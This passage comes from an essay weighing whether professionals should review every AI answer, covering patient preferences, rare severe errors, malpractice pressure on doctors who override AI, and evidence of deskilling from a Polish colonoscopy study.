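A patient's or client's preferences are a different kind of missing information. Two patients with the same disease can reasonably choose different treatments, so a benchmark with one right answer can't score that choice. Rodman told The Guardian, in remarks that Angelo quotes, that patients want people "to guide them through life or death decisions". That is a good reason for patients to talk with a professional, who can learn what matters to them, but not for the professional to recheck a diagnosis that the AI makes more reliably.

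Rare, severe errors can justify review even when it lowers average accuracy. In the first example, the reviewer's corrections raise accuracy by 4.0 points and the reviewer's new errors lower it by 4.5, so review would still reduce total harm if the corrected errors were, on average, more than 12.5% worse than the new ones. But reviewers would need to be good at catching the worst errors, and nobody has established that they are. They miss more errors when errors are rare, and they can introduce severe ones. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, AI help mainly prevented the physicians' worst performances, so the serious mistakes often came from physicians working without it.

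An attentive reader can catch some errors. One physician in that trial noticed that the tool had described a patient as having a fever, although the recorded temperature was 99.6 °F, below the usual threshold of 100.4 °F. When the physician pointed out the mistake, the tool's reply acknowledged it.

Accountability is the weakest argument for reviewing every answer, because a named person can be responsible for a system without reading everything it produces. Accountability can also distort the review. Bettelheim (2026), in *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy*, reports research suggesting that doctors who override AI may be more likely to lose a malpractice suit. A doctor worried about this might stop overriding correct answers, but might also accept a wrong one despite good reasons to doubt it. If the doctor becomes equally reluctant to override right and wrong answers,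 the balance between corrections and damage stays the same, and the patient loses whatever protection the doctor's extra knowledge gave.

### Deskilling

These calculations treat the reviewer's skill as fixed, but relying on AI may erode it, an effect called deskilling. If the reviewer in the first example came to correct 30% of wrong answers instead of 40%, the net loss from review would grow from 0.5 points to 1.5, even if the AI stayed the same.

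The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look for growths in the bowel and AI software can mark suspected growths on the screen. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced such software. They compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without AI in the three months after. The share of patients in whom the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%.

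The study was observational, so something other than lost skill may explain the fall. The number of examinations, with and without AI, rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second, and busier doctors may have looked less carefully. In the second period, even examinations with AI found adenomas in only 25.3% of patients, below the rate before doctors had the software. This suggests tiredness or a healthier group of patients, though it doesn't rule out lost skill. Three months is also a short time to lose a skill built over thousands of examinations.

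Spotting a growth on a moving image is quite different from noticing that an answer omits an exception, so the size of the fall is weak evidence about search tools. Everett and colleagues name deskilling as a risk, but their one-hour sessions were too short to detect it.

Keeping a person in the loop does not necessarily prevent the loss of skill. The Polish doctors controlled the camera and made the decisions throughout. Having people audit the AI's answers instead doesn't solve the problem, because an auditor also has to recognise a wrong answer. A more promising safeguard is for professionals to regularly research some questions without AI, which would also show whether their unaided accuracy was falling. This may matter most for people in training, because a junior lawyer who has always started from an AI answer may never have learned to look for an outer deadline.
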